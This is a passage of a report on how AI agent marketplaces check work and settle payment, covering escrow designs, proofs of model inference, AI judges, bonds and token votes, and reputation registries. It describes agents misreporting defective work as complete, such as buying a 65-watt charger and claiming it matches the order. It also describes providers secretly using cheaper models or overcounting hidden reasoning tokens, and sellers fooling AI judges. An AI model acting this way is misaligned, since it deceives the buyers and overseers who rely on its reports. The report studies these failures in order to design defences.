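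When nobody objects, this costs little but adds a delay. It works only if the program gives the same result every time and an honest challenger is watching who can recognise the error and afford the dispute. *SoK* also points out that the challenge and any dispute must end before the task's deadline. Under ERC-8183, the draft escrow standard, the buyer could take a refund for good work if a dispute ran past the expiry date.

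The main danger is that a bad result can stand because nobody checked it. Suppose a check costs $50. A buyer with $4,000 at stake should check if the probability of fraud is above 1.25%, but an outsider who earns $500 for catching a fraud needs a probability above 10%. As cheating becomes rarer, outsiders have less reason to check. The buyer should therefore check the result itself or pay someone a fee for checking, whether or not they find fraud.

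### TessPay's receipts

The escrow in *TessPay* requires a "Proof of Task Execution" before it releases money. A contract lists the evidence that the seller's agent must produce. While the agent works, a tool called TLSNotary creates cryptographic evidence of its exchanges with web servers, including the message that assigned the task, the call to an AI model and the calls to outside tools. A group of validators checks this evidence and combines it with a signed record of the agent's inputs and outputs and, where required, a report from secure hardware. The escrow pays once it has confirmed the fingerprint of this bundle.

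Larger payments need more evidence. Payments under $10 may need only a simple receipt, those from $10 to $1,000 need the full procedure, and those above $1,000 need several notaries or secure hardware. The $4,000 image order would fall in the top group, where the buyer might also get a challenge period.

Most of these receipts prove only that a process ran. They could show that the agent called a labelling model 10,000 times, even if every label was wrong. They are more useful when another server's reply comes close to confirming the outcome, such as a shop's confirmation that it has accepted an order. In the image order, a receipt could prove that the named inspector's server reported 490 correct labels. *TessPay* leaves checking output quality to future work and gives no measurements, so its cost and speed are unknown.

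### A402's encrypted results

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A402*, use secure hardware to link the work, the payment and the delivery. The buyer first puts money into a payment channel, which lets two parties update their balances without recording each payment on a blockchain. Each request then goes through four steps:

1. The buyer's "vault", a program in secure hardware, reserves the price and forwards the request.
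2. The seller's registered program does the work in its own secure hardware. It chooses a secret number *t*, encrypts the result with it and creates an unfinished signature for the payment.
3. The vault checks the unfinished signature and approves the payment.
4. The seller reveals *t* to collect the money, and the vault uses *t* to decrypt the result.

If the vault stops responding, the seller can finish the signature and collect payment through the blockchain. The seller's program has already published *T* = *t* · *G*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Computing *T* from *t* is easy, but the reverse is infeasible. Anyone who knows *t* can finish the signature, and anyone who has both the finished and unfinished signatures can calculate *t*. The seller therefore can't take the money without revealing *t*, the key to the result. The secure hardware acts as the third party that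 fair exchange has been proven to need.

Li and colleagues calculate that 100 requests cost $3.35 in Ethereum fees, compared with $95.02 for x402. The x402 figure assumes a fee of 94 cents per transfer. Most x402 payments on Base are under ten cents, so fees there are presumably far lower and the saving would be much smaller. Requests took 0.34 to 0.37 seconds, but a fixed delay of 0.2 seconds stood in for the service. The experiment therefore tested the payment system and not the overhead of running a real model in secure hardware. Li and colleagues also leave side-channel attacks out of their analysis.

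By itself, A402 proves only that the registered program ran, so a bad labelling program would get paid as reliably as a good one. When the terms are objective, the parties could fix this by including the acceptance test in the registered program. If the program does not create the unfinished signature when work fails the test, the seller cannot collect payment for that work.

### Correct results and wrong payments

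The fingerprint test in *SoK* shows why payment has to depend on the check. Nine of the 64 correct answers were not in the required format. The researchers also replayed every answer with either the input evidence or the fingerprint swapped.

Being flexible about format is sensible only when something else checks the content. When the escrow checked only who had approved the work, a rule that tidied up badly formatted answers increased payments for altered cases from 110 of 128 to all 128. Without the rule, the escrow had rejected the other 18 for their format. When the escrow checked the fingerprint against the right document, the rule increased payments for correct work from 55 to 64 and let through none of the altered cases.

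At the prices Li and colleagues assume, running one of these checks on Ethereum would cost about $10 to $68 for documents of up to 42 kilobytes. For larger files, it makes more sense to run the check elsewhere and give the escrow a proof, a hardware report or a result that others can challenge.

### When the service is a model

A buyer that pays for access to an AI model receives text and usually can't tell which model wrote it. Song lists ways in which a provider could save money without telling the customer:

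- use a smaller model when demand is high
- store the model's numbers less precisely
- drop earlier parts of the conversation
- reduce the amount of reasoning
- reuse an answer to a similar request

Anthropic adds that a routing service between the customer and the provider could swap the model. A signed receipt naming the model isn't much help, because the signer may be the one cheating.

A buyer can often check a random sample of replies instead of demanding a proof for every one. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for a tenth of its replies. A buyer that demands proofs for 50 random replies would have a 99.5% chance of catching it, and the proofs would cost $3.20 at Solberg's price. The buyer must choose the replies after receiving them, so that the provider can't save the better model for the ones it will have to prove. Each proof must also cover the text the buyer received.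 FlashProve checks only a single token by default, which would leave most of a reply untested.

Proof that a reply came from the committed model does not establish which model that is. If Sable's weights are public, anyone can compute their fingerprint and compare it with the provider's. If the weights are secret, the proof shows only that the provider used the model it committed to, which could have been a cheaper model than Sable all along.

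Song's design avoids the whole-number version by checking random parts of the computation as the provider ran it, with an allowance for rounding. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work for the proof. The design needs far more than 50 samples because the provider generates the random choices from its own commitment and can secretly retry until it gets a lucky set. If an outsider supplies the randomness, the design needs only 153 samples, though for a somewhat weaker guarantee.

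Billing is a separate problem. A customer with the provider's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can count the tokens in the visible reply but not those in hidden reasoning that it never receives. A provider could report 8,000 reasoning tokens when the model produced 5,000. A proof that the right model wrote the visible answer wouldn't reveal the overcount unless it also covered the reasoning and the token count.

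*SoK* found that none of the proof and hardware systems it assessed showed how much computation a particular customer's task had used. *TessPay* keeps logs of token use, but the seller's agent supplies the figures. A fingerprint of the log prevents later changes but doesn't ensure that the original figures were true. Song's design is better because it includes the reported usage in the response that the proof covers. Even then, a provider could report usage accurately and still overcharge by instructing its model to think for longer than necessary.

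Agents can avoid most of this by agreeing on a fixed price for a result. The buyer then doesn't need to know how many tokens the seller used. If the price must depend on usage, a spending limit at least caps the buyer's loss.

### The image order, term by term

| Term | Can a machine prove it? | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 images, at least 1,024 pixels wide | Yes, by opening every file | A small image stretched to 1,024 pixels would pass |
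| No image appears twice | Only for exact copies | Changing one pixel gives an image a new fingerprint |
| Every image has a label | Yes | The label could be wrong |
| Delivery by 15 January | Yes, if the checking program records when it received the files | Nothing important |
| A named model wrote the labels | Yes, with a proof of inference or secure hardware | The model could be wrong |
| The labels are accurate | No | A second model can check a sample, but it may make the same mistakes |
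| The images suit the buyer's search tool | Partly, with a minimum score on 200 phone pictures | Shoppers may upload pictures unlike those 200 |
| The seller gives the images to nobody else | No | Anyone can copy the files |

A seller that only has to deliver a certain number of wide, labelled files could copy one photograph 10,000 times, just as the sorting agent could return an empty list. The check for exact copies would catch this but would miss copies with small changes, so the agents should also agree on a measure of similarity and a limit for it.

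The search-tool test is worth the most effort because it comes closest to what the buyer wants. The agents would agree on the training program, the pass mark and the number of attempts. The buyer would give the seller a few sample phone pictures and a fingerprint of the full set of 200. The seller couldn't tailor its images to the hidden pictures, and the buyer couldn't swap in harder pictures after seeing the score.

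Secure hardware suits this test well. The program could receive the seller's images and the buyer's pictures in encrypted form, train the tool and calculate the score without showing either side the other's files. If the images passed, the program would release the payment and the key together, much as A402 does. If they failed, the buyer would keep its $4,000 and have no images to copy. Training wouldn't have to give the same result twice, because the agents would have agreed to accept the score from a single run.

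## Evaluators for work that needs judgment

Suppose the image order also requires the pictures to look professional. No simple measurement can determine that, so for the requirement to affect payment, someone has to look at the pictures and give an opinion. Importers have long bought such opinions from inspection companies.

### The inspection certificate

The coffee importer can make payment depend on a certificate from an inspector who samples the beans in Santos before the carrier loads them. Either side may pay the fee. The exporter often books the inspection because the coffee is in its warehouse, so a careful importer names the inspector in the letter of credit. Trafigura and Gupta's companies disputed the choice of inspector before anyone opened the containers sold as nickel.

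A certificate normally covers the samples the inspector took, as they were on that day. If the inspector opened 30 of 1,000 bags, the beans in the other 970 may be worse, and good beans can still get wet at sea.

Inspectors also accept little liability. The general conditions of SGS, one of the largest inspection companies, cap its liability at ten times the fee or $20,000, whichever is less. For a $600 inspection the cap is $6,000, though a mistake might cost the importer $200,000. A company that insured every cargo it sampled would have to charge far more than $600. With the cap, the importer relies mostly on the inspector's reputation.

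The sales contract may also take away the buyer's claim against the seller. In *Toepfer v Continental Grain* (1973), an official inspector wrongly certified American durum wheat as "hard amber". The contract made the certificate final on quality, so the English Court of Appeal held the buyer to the certificate.

In the mid-1970s, federal investigators found that inspectors at American grain ports had taken bribes to pass dirty ships and overgrade grain. Private agencies employed many of these inspectors under federal licences, and some of the agencies had close ties to the grain trade. Prosecutors charged dozens of people, and in 1976 Congress created a federal service to take charge of inspecting grain exports.

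An AI evaluator is much cheaper and faster than a human inspector, but the buyer or seller may have even less recourse against it. As *SoK* points out, the draft escrow standard ERC-8183 lets the buyer choose an evaluator that has posted no bond. The evaluator attests only that it approves the work. If it is wrong, it owes nothing under the standard and is likely to lose, at most, future business.

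### Fourteen models mark 120 answers

To test how well models judge work, the same researchers had 14 of them mark 120 answers from HelpSteer2, a public collection of answers that people have rated for helpfulness. The researchers ran eight of the models themselves and used a commercial service for the other six. The sample had 24 answers at each human score from zero to four. The researchers treated scores of three or more as acceptable, so 48 answers were acceptable and 72 were below standard. Each model received the request, the answer and a marking guide, but not the human score. The researchers counted a mark of three or more as approval.

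The last column of the table is the approval rate for acceptable answers minus the rate for below-standard ones. A judge that approved at random would score about zero.

| Judge | Below-standard answers approved, out of 72 | Acceptable answers not approved, out of 48 | Difference in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 | 13 points |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 | 26 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 | 34 points |
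| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 | 26 points |

The models got better at telling good answers from bad as their size increased from 2B to 9B parameters. Qwen3.6 Plus approved the fewest bad answers, but mainly because it was stricter, and it also rejected more than half of the acceptable ones.

None of these judges would be good enough for the image order. The seller's cost is 62.5% of the price, so honest work pays better than submitting worthless files only if the judge's approval rate is more than 62.5 percentage points higher for honest work. Suppose Qwen3.5 9B approved image sets at the same rates as it approved answers. An honest seller would spend $2,500 for about a 60% chance of receiving $4,000, and would lose $83 on average. A seller that sent worthless files at no cost would make about $1,056 on average.

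Some models also failed to return a usable mark. GLM-5.3 returned none for 39 answers, in 38 cases because it reached its 1,024-token limit. In an escrow, a missing mark has the same effect as an evaluator who doesn't respond.

Other models gave a mark in the wrong format. The researchers ran every decision through the ERC-8183 escrow, with and without a rule that extracted a clear mark from badly formatted text. The rule produced 67 extra payments, 40 of them for below-standard answers. A similar rule had let through only correct work when a program checked fingerprints, but here the payments depended on the models' opinions, some of which were bad.

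### Adding a second and third judge

The researchers tested whether a buyer could rely on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. They ran the test with three small models, Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 3 3B.

| Judges | Rule for approval | Below-standard answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen approves | 19 |
| Qwen and Gemma | Both approve | 17 |
| Qwen, Gemma and Ministral | All three approve | 13 |
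| Qwen, Gemma and Ministral | Any two approve | 34 |

Gemma didn't catch any mistakes. The count fell from 19 to 17 only because Gemma gave no usable mark on two answers. It gave all the others the same marks as Qwen did.

Adding Ministral could raise or lower the count, depending on the voting rule. A new judge can only block approvals if all the judges must agree, but it can supply a missing vote if two out of three are enough. Qwen, the strictest judge, had approved only two bad answers besides the 17 that Gemma also approved, so at least 15 of the 17 additional approvals under the majority rule must have come from Gemma and Ministral outvoting it.

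Requiring all three models to agree also hurt sellers, because it left more acceptable answers unapproved and more cases undecided. Majority voting reduced both problems.

Larger committees didn't help much. The researchers tried every committee of one, three, five or seven from the eight models they ran themselves, with majority voting. At every size, the median committee approved 44 or 45 of the 72 bad answers. Five of the eight models approved more than half of the bad answers on their own, so most committees had a lenient majority. Seven-member committees approved between 42 and 50 bad answers, compared with 19 to 67 for single models. A buyer who uses a large committee instead of a single model is therefore less likely to get a terrible result, but gives up the chance of picking the best judge.

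The exact rates wouldn't carry over to a marketplace. The researchers chose equal numbers of answers at each score, whereas most paid work may be good. Scores are also partly subjective, since one person might reasonably give a three to an answer that another rates a two, and helpfulness is a looser standard than a contract term. All the committees used small models, and newer models may well judge better. The effect of the voting rule depends less on the models, because a third judge of any ability can supply a missing vote.

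### Taking the seller's word for it

A judge's verdict also depends on what it reads, much of which the seller may have written. *SoK* cites experiments in which the wording of listings affected what AI shoppers bought.

*RAILS*, published in June 2026, proposes a system for deciding whether agents have done what they promised, and tests how far AI judges trust an agent's own report. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, who wrote it, both work at Evolutionairy AI in Toronto and describe a planned rollout of RAILS products, so they have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary AI judges aren't enough. They have released their code and data, which makes the results easier to check.

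In one test, nine models from four companies evaluated 180 invented cases, mostly about an agent that said it had completed a task. In one group of cases, the work was defective and the only evidence was the agent's own report. Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 96.7% of this work, Mistral Large 86.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 43.3% and GPT-5.4 mini 30.0%. GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models in the test (Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) approved none.

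The four cautious models look much better because they refused all the defective work, but they hadn't detected the defects. They also approved no more than half of the legitimate work. Some of the cases came in pairs with the same task, fix and wording, where the work was sound in one and defective in the other. No model approved the sound work in these pairs more often than the defective work. A newer model couldn't do better on them, because nothing in the text distinguishes the sound case from the defective one.

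When the file included a securely recorded log naming the failed tests, the same nine models each caught every defect. A buyer may therefore gain more from giving its evaluator better evidence than from paying for a better model.

*SoK* suggests a partial remedy for persuasive wording. If a system converts all messages that state the same facts into the same standard form, a decision based only on that form can't change with the wording. For example, an image evaluator could receive the files and the order but not the seller's description of their quality. This doesn't work as well for a report or a legal opinion, because the evaluator has to read the text that might mislead it in order to assess the work.

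### What it costs to buy a vote

An evaluator may take a bribe to approve work it knows is bad. If the evaluator has not posted a bond, the bribe only has to cover the future business it might lose. For a new identity, that could be a few dollars, however much money is in escrow.

Bonds make it more expensive to bribe evaluators. Suppose three evaluators each deposit a bond *b*, and payment requires approval from two of them. An evaluator that gives a false approval has a 30% chance of losing its bond, an expected loss of 0.3*b*, so the seller has to pay at least 0.6*b* for two votes. If getting bad images approved would gain the seller $4,000, bribery is unprofitable when each bond is above $6,667.

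These figures apply the earlier bond formula, *b* > *g*/(*tq*), with *t* = 2, *q* = 0.3 and *g* = $4,000.

The proof in *SoK* assumes that:

- payment needs more than one approval but not everyone's
- evaluators care only about money, and the briber can make its promises binding
- honest evaluators reject the bad work
- false approval brings no extra reward or saving from the system itself
- each bond covers this job alone
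- an evaluator can lose its bond for a false vote even if the bribe fails to release the payment
- the lost bond doesn't find its way back to the briber

Some of these conditions would be easy to break in practice. If one $6,667 bond covers ten jobs at once, an evaluator can sell ten votes and lose the bond only once. If the rules pay forfeited bonds to the remaining evaluators, a seller that owns two evaluators who forfeit their bonds may recover part of the penalty through a third it owns.

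The three bonds come to $20,000 for a $4,000 order. Tying up that money for two weeks costs about $77 at 10% annual interest. Honest mistakes could cost more. An evaluator that mistakenly approves bad work in 5% of jobs, and loses its bond for 30% of those mistakes, loses an average of $100 per job. Three evaluators would need $300 in fees to cover these losses, before any pay for their work.

An evaluator can avoid this loss by rejecting anything doubtful, since the penalty applies only to false approvals. The researchers warn that such a penalty may leave sellers of good work unpaid. A penalty for false rejections would help, but someone has to establish that a vote was false. Two honest people can disagree about whether a picture is "professional", and it is hard to justify taking $6,667 from either of them.

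### Nine judges that count as fewer than three

Honest judges can all be wrong together. Models may share training data or search results, and the same misleading picture may fool all of them. If every pair of judges has the same correlation *r* between their errors, then *n* judges provide only as much independent evidence as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

separate ones. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.3 count as 9/3.4, or about 2.6. A hundred would count as 3.3, and no number of them could count as more than 3.33.

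The formula also assumes that every judge is equally likely to be wrong. It measures how much the share of wrong votes varies, which isn't quite the same as how often the majority is wrong. Suppose each of nine judges is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about 2% of the time. If instead all nine make the same decision for the same reason in 30% of jobs, and err independently in the rest, the correlation is 0.3 and the majority is wrong 7.4% of the time (0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2%). Adding judges could not bring this below 6%, because in 6% of jobs they are all wrong together.

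Correlations of this size occur in practice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine AI judges, making them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas we would expect nine independent judges with the same error rates to all be wrong on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges on its main test, and to 3.36 and 2.89 on two others.

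A unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Before hiring nine judges, a buyer should test them on jobs whose answers it already knows and see how often they are wrong on the same jobs. A human reviewer or a program that checks a different part of the work may add more than another model would.

Bonds don't prevent errors that all the judges share, either. A seller that finds pictures that fool every judge doesn't need to bribe any of them. If finding such pictures costs $50, the committee offers at most $50 of protection against this seller, even with bonds of $6,667 or more.

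### Juries and token votes

Some systems leave difficult cases to people who have put up money. Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, draws jurors at random, and those who deposit more are more likely to be drawn. A juror can't gain influence by splitting a deposit among several identities.

UMA, another blockchain service, usually avoids a vote. Its "optimistic oracle" reports facts about the world to programs that can't observe them, using the same bonds and challenges as optimistic acceptance. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the challenge period lasts between two hours and two days, and people dispute about 1.5% of answers. UMA's token holders vote on disputed answers over another two to four days, and those who vote the wrong way lose money.

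UMA has no independent way to check which answer is correct, so it accepts the result of the vote. *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) explains that this gives voters a reason to choose the answer they expect the majority to choose, even if they believe another. This usually works because voters expect others to choose the true answer. It can fail when a few large token holders want a different result.

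Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, uses UMA to settle disputes. In March 2025 it had a $7 million market on whether President Trump would secure a minerals agreement with Ukraine by the end of the month. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reports that the market paid out as "Yes" on 25 March although nobody had confirmed a deal. One holder had allegedly used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, about a quarter of the votes. A quarter wouldn't have been enough alone, so other voters must also have chosen "Yes", either because they believed it was correct or because they expected it to win.

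By October 2025, five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported that nine holders had half the voting power in a dispute over what counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities. The voters may also have bets of their own. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the result.

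Honest voters can also disagree about what a rule means. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) describes a bet on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale on 1 June. Polymarket told voters that confirmation after the deadline didn't count, while some traders argued that only the date of the sale mattered. The same argument could arise over an image order due on 15 January if the seller delivers on the 14th and the storage company signs its receipt on the 16th. The agents should specify whether the deadline applies to the delivery or to the proof of it.

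AI models can predict these votes fairly well. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) gave five models web access and asked them to settle 259 disputed markets using only information from before each vote. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with UMA 89.58% of the time. This score measures agreement with the voters, so a model would have lost a point for being right about a market the voters got wrong. The study also doesn't compare the models with a simple rule such as always answering "No".

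The models were much worse at predicting disputes. When they read only a market's rules, the best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agents probably can't avoid disputes just by having a model check the order for ambiguities.

A jury might judge quite well whether the images look professional, because that is close to asking what most people would think. It would do worse on a security review, where most jurors would have to guess. Either way, the seller would have to show the jurors the work, and a juror who has seen 10,000 image files can copy them. Jurors could look at a small random sample instead, if the order allowed it.

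### RAILS and the evidence behind a verdict

*RAILS* tries to control judges by controlling which evidence they can use. It sorts evidence into six classes according to where it comes from.

| Class | Source | Example from the image order |
|---|---|---|
| SELF | The seller's agent, unsigned | A message that says "all labels checked" |
| SIGN | The seller's agent, signed | The signed manifest |
| WIT | A third-party witness, signed | The named inspector's report |
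| REC | An outside system with no stake in the result, signed | The storage company's receipt for 10,000 files |
| ATT | Secure hardware or something similar | A signed count from a program that opened the files |
| PROOF | A cryptographic proof | A proof that every image is at least 1,024 pixels wide |

The paper ranks each class above the ones before it, except that it ranks neither WIT nor REC above the other. WIT is a witness's report of having seen something, and REC is a receipt showing that an outside system processed something.

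Before the work starts, the two sides agree on the weakest class of evidence that can support a payment decision. Several verifiers, which can be programs, models or people, then judge the work. Each gives a verdict and lists the evidence it relied on. If any of that evidence is weaker than the agreed minimum, the verdict gets no weight. The system combines the remaining verdicts, giving more weight to verifiers with better track records.

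In one example, a user asks an agent to buy a 100-watt laptop charger for no more than $60. The agent buys a 65-watt model for $45 and reports that it matches the request. A language model accepts the report and approves the purchase, but its verdict doesn't count because the floor for judging performance is REC. Another verifier checks a specification from an outside source, finds that the charger is 65 watts, and rejects the purchase. A record that the user authorised the spending doesn't change this result.

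The system guarantees that no financially material settlement will rest on evidence below the agreed floor. The proof is short because the rules already forbid such settlements. The researchers found no violations in about 1.23 million simulated cases under attack, and they describe this as a test that the software follows its rules. The guarantee assumes that verifiers honestly list what they relied on, that the system assigns evidence to the right class, and that the parties really agreed to the floor in the contract.

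With these rules, the system approved none of the defective work in the earlier test. But for cases that had only an agent's own report, one line of code rejecting all such reports would have done as well. The researchers acknowledge a similar limit in cases where an informal note revealed the defect. Because the note was below the floor, the system couldn't use it to find the work defective and returned "unverifiable". The parties then need a separate rule for who gets the money, and an honest seller could lose $4,000 because its evidence was of the wrong kind.

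A high floor makes that more common. In a simulation with orders from $1 to $100,000, a fixed floor of ATT let nothing through on weak evidence. When the system allowed signed evidence for small orders and required ATT or better for large ones, it cleared 40.7%. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan also say their system adds little when the buyer can easily check the work, which would include many of the simple purchases agents make now.

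Evidence above the floor can still mislead, because its class depends on its source and on how hard it is to forge. A count from secure hardware is in the ATT class even if the items counted are 10,000 copies of one photograph. An honest verifier can also read a genuine document and draw the wrong conclusion. Good evidence also cannot correct an order that asked for the wrong thing.

Raising the floor can exclude the most important evidence. The inspector's signed opinion that the pictures look professional is in the WIT class, so a verifier with a floor of ATT couldn't rely on it. The verifier could still rely on an accurate count of 10,000 pictures, even if the pictures were ugly.

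## What stands behind the promise: reputation, collateral and legal recourse

Even if an evaluator correctly rules that the images are worthless, the buyer may get nothing back. A refund requires that someone has the money and that the buyer can collect it. In the coffee sale, a bank owes the exporter $400,000, and both traders have names, addresses and assets that a court could seize. Two agents that meet on a marketplace may know only each other's wallet address and rating.

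### Why exporters trust banks

For the exporter, a letter of credit is an unsecured promise. If the Hamburg bank fails before it pays, the exporter has to claim its money alongside the bank's other creditors. Exporters accept this risk because regulators inspect banks and make them hold capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before creditors lose anything.

A bank needs little capital behind each promise. Under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, a short-term credit tied to a shipment of goods generally counts as a loan of 20% of its face value. If the customer is an ordinary company and the minimum capital ratio of 8% applies, the bank needs $6,400 of capital for the coffee credit (20% × 8% × $400,000), before any extra buffers. This is enough because a bank has many customers and few default at once.

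Escrow removes the risk of a bank failure, but if the locked money is a stablecoin, the seller still depends on its issuer. In March 2023, the stablecoin USDC fell below 90 cents after its issuer, Circle, disclosed that $3.3 billion of its reserves were at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. The price recovered within days, after the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits. A seller that needed its money before then would have taken a loss even though the escrow was fully funded.

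Escrow secures only the buyer's promise to pay. If the seller has already received the money when a fault appears, the buyer has to rely on the seller's reputation, on collateral or on the courts.

### ERC-8004 and its 173,000 agents

ERC-8004, the draft Ethereum standard for agents' identities and reputations, aims to help agents judge counterparties they have never dealt with. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed three public registries:

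- The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token, which links to a file describing the agent and its services.
- The Reputation Registry stores clients' ratings. A rating can link to a file about the job, but doesn't have to.
- The Validation Registry records independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who has run the job again.

The owner of an identity token can transfer it, so a seller with a good record can sell that record to a cheat. A draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required an agent to sign a permission before a client could rate it, but warned that fake clients could still inflate ratings. The version now in use drops this requirement and lets anyone rate an agent except its owner and authorised operators.

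In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every record from the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains, from the registries' launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They also downloaded the files linked in those records and measured the cost of submitting a rating. Nobody had yet deployed the Validation Registry on these blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
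|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
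| Median cost of submitting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Many of the empty registrations are probably harmless. Some platforms register identities in bulk and hand them out to users, and reserving a name before launching a service is legitimate. But the number of registered agents is a poor measure of how many are offering services.

The researchers flagged reviewers whose wallets received their first money from the same source. This method could flag some honest reviewers, since an exchange or a platform may fund many customers' wallets. However, the largest groups also moved from agent to agent giving the same scores with the same tags, which looks much more like automation. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers submitted all 29,444 ratings.

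Forging a reputation is also very cheap. An image seller with ten ratings averaging 80 could raise its average to 90 by adding ten ratings of 100, which would cost 2.7 cents on Base. The registry doesn't cap ratings, so a single rating of 200 would also be enough. A rival could ruin the seller's reputation just as easily. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

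Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring every rating to refer to a real payment or task. Those changes would stop the crudest attacks. But a seller can buy from itself and review the purchase, and Ling and colleagues found that a fifth of x402 payments on Base were already circular. A genuine payment record also doesn't show what the seller delivered. *SoK* reports that the 219 readable feedback files covered only 12 agents and that none named a task.

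*AgentValve* (2026) uses trust between agents to limit fake identities. Honest agents limit how much trust they extend to others, and a group of fakes can't raise the total extended to it by adding members or praising itself. This is closer to how Florentine bankers worked, relying on correspondents they knew rather than on praise from strangers.

These figures come from the first few months of a new system in which little money was at stake. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received 70 cents. Buyers with more to lose may insist on better evidence, but for now a high ERC-8004 score is a poor reason to pay an unknown seller $4,000 in advance.

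### When a good name is worth cashing in

Even an accurate reputation may not keep a seller honest. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either protect its reputation or use it to steal once and then start again. A better reputation brings in more business, which increases both what the agent would lose by stealing and how much it could steal.

Suppose an agent handles $20,000 a week buying advertising for its clients and keeps 5%, or $1,000, as its fee. If it steals the $20,000 and spends $1,000 setting up a new identity, it gains $19,000, which is 19 weeks of fees. The theft is therefore profitable if the new identity can win back the same business in less than 19 weeks. If a client entrusts the agent with an extra $100,000, stealing would be profitable even if rebuilding took more than two years.

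The cost of registering a new identity matters much less here than the time it takes to become trusted again. A market can lengthen that time by giving newcomers only small jobs, though this holds back honest newcomers too.

A deposit that the agent loses if it steals is another deterrent. Let θ be the share of clients' money it can steal, *f* its fee as a share of that money, *R* the cost of starting again, *v* the money it handles and *a* the cost of tying up each dollar of the deposit. If the agent cares only about this week and good work costs it nothing, the deposit has to be at least this share of the money it handles:

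(θ − *f* − *R*/*v*)/(1 − *a*).

With these figures and 10% annual interest, that comes to about 90%, or $18,000. Tying up that sum costs the agent roughly $35 a week, which it can afford on a $1,000 fee if it has the cash. An agent that values its future business needs a smaller deposit. Gatta and colleagues point out that a deposit also makes honest work less profitable, so a large one may lead the agent to put less effort into quality.

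### Medieval merchants who traded on reputation

The Maghribi traders, whom Avner Greif described in 1989, are a well-known example in economic history of reputation working across long distances. These Jewish merchants traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and left hundreds of letters in a Cairo synagogue. They often sent goods to representatives overseas who could easily have stolen them.

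Greif argued that the merchants kept these representatives honest by hiring only members of their own group, paying them enough to make the work worth keeping, and refusing to hire anyone who had cheated any member. Letters carried news of cheating between ports. If a cheat later traded on his own account, others could cheat him without being punished.

Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modelled a system for merchants who didn't know one another, based on the fairs of medieval Champagne. Before trading, a merchant pays a judge to check whether the other party has any unpaid judgments. If the other party then cheats, a merchant who checked can bring a complaint. The judge can't force the loser to pay, but records any failure to do so, and merchants who check will then refuse to deal with him. For suitable costs and rewards, everyone does best by checking, trading honestly and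 paying any judgment.

Other historians doubt that reputation was so important. In 2012, Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued that the Maghribi traders used courts and did business with outsiders, and that the letters provide little evidence of collective boycotts. Greif disputed their reading of the letters. Edwards and Ogilvie also argued that public officials at the Champagne fairs could compel merchants to pay, so the model, in which a private judge has no such power, didn't match the real fairs.

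Neither side of this debate gives much support for relying on reputation alone between AI agents. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, even the best-known reputation networks needed courts. Even if Greif is right that reputation worked among the Maghribi traders, a trader who cheated would have found it very hard to take on a new name and family and start again with a clean record.

The judge's register is still a better model for an agent marketplace than an average of ratings. It records unpaid judgments from one known source, so a seller can't offset them by buying good ratings. But a newly created seller also has no unpaid judgments, so the marketplace would have to tie each entry to a real firm or charge a deposit that makes starting over expensive.

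### Separating the fee from the money at risk

The Agentic Risk Standard, which *Quantifying Trust* proposes, adds insurance to escrow. It treats an agent's fee separately from the "principal", which here means client money that the agent must handle before anyone can check the result. (In the rest of this section, a principal is still the person or firm an agent acts for.)

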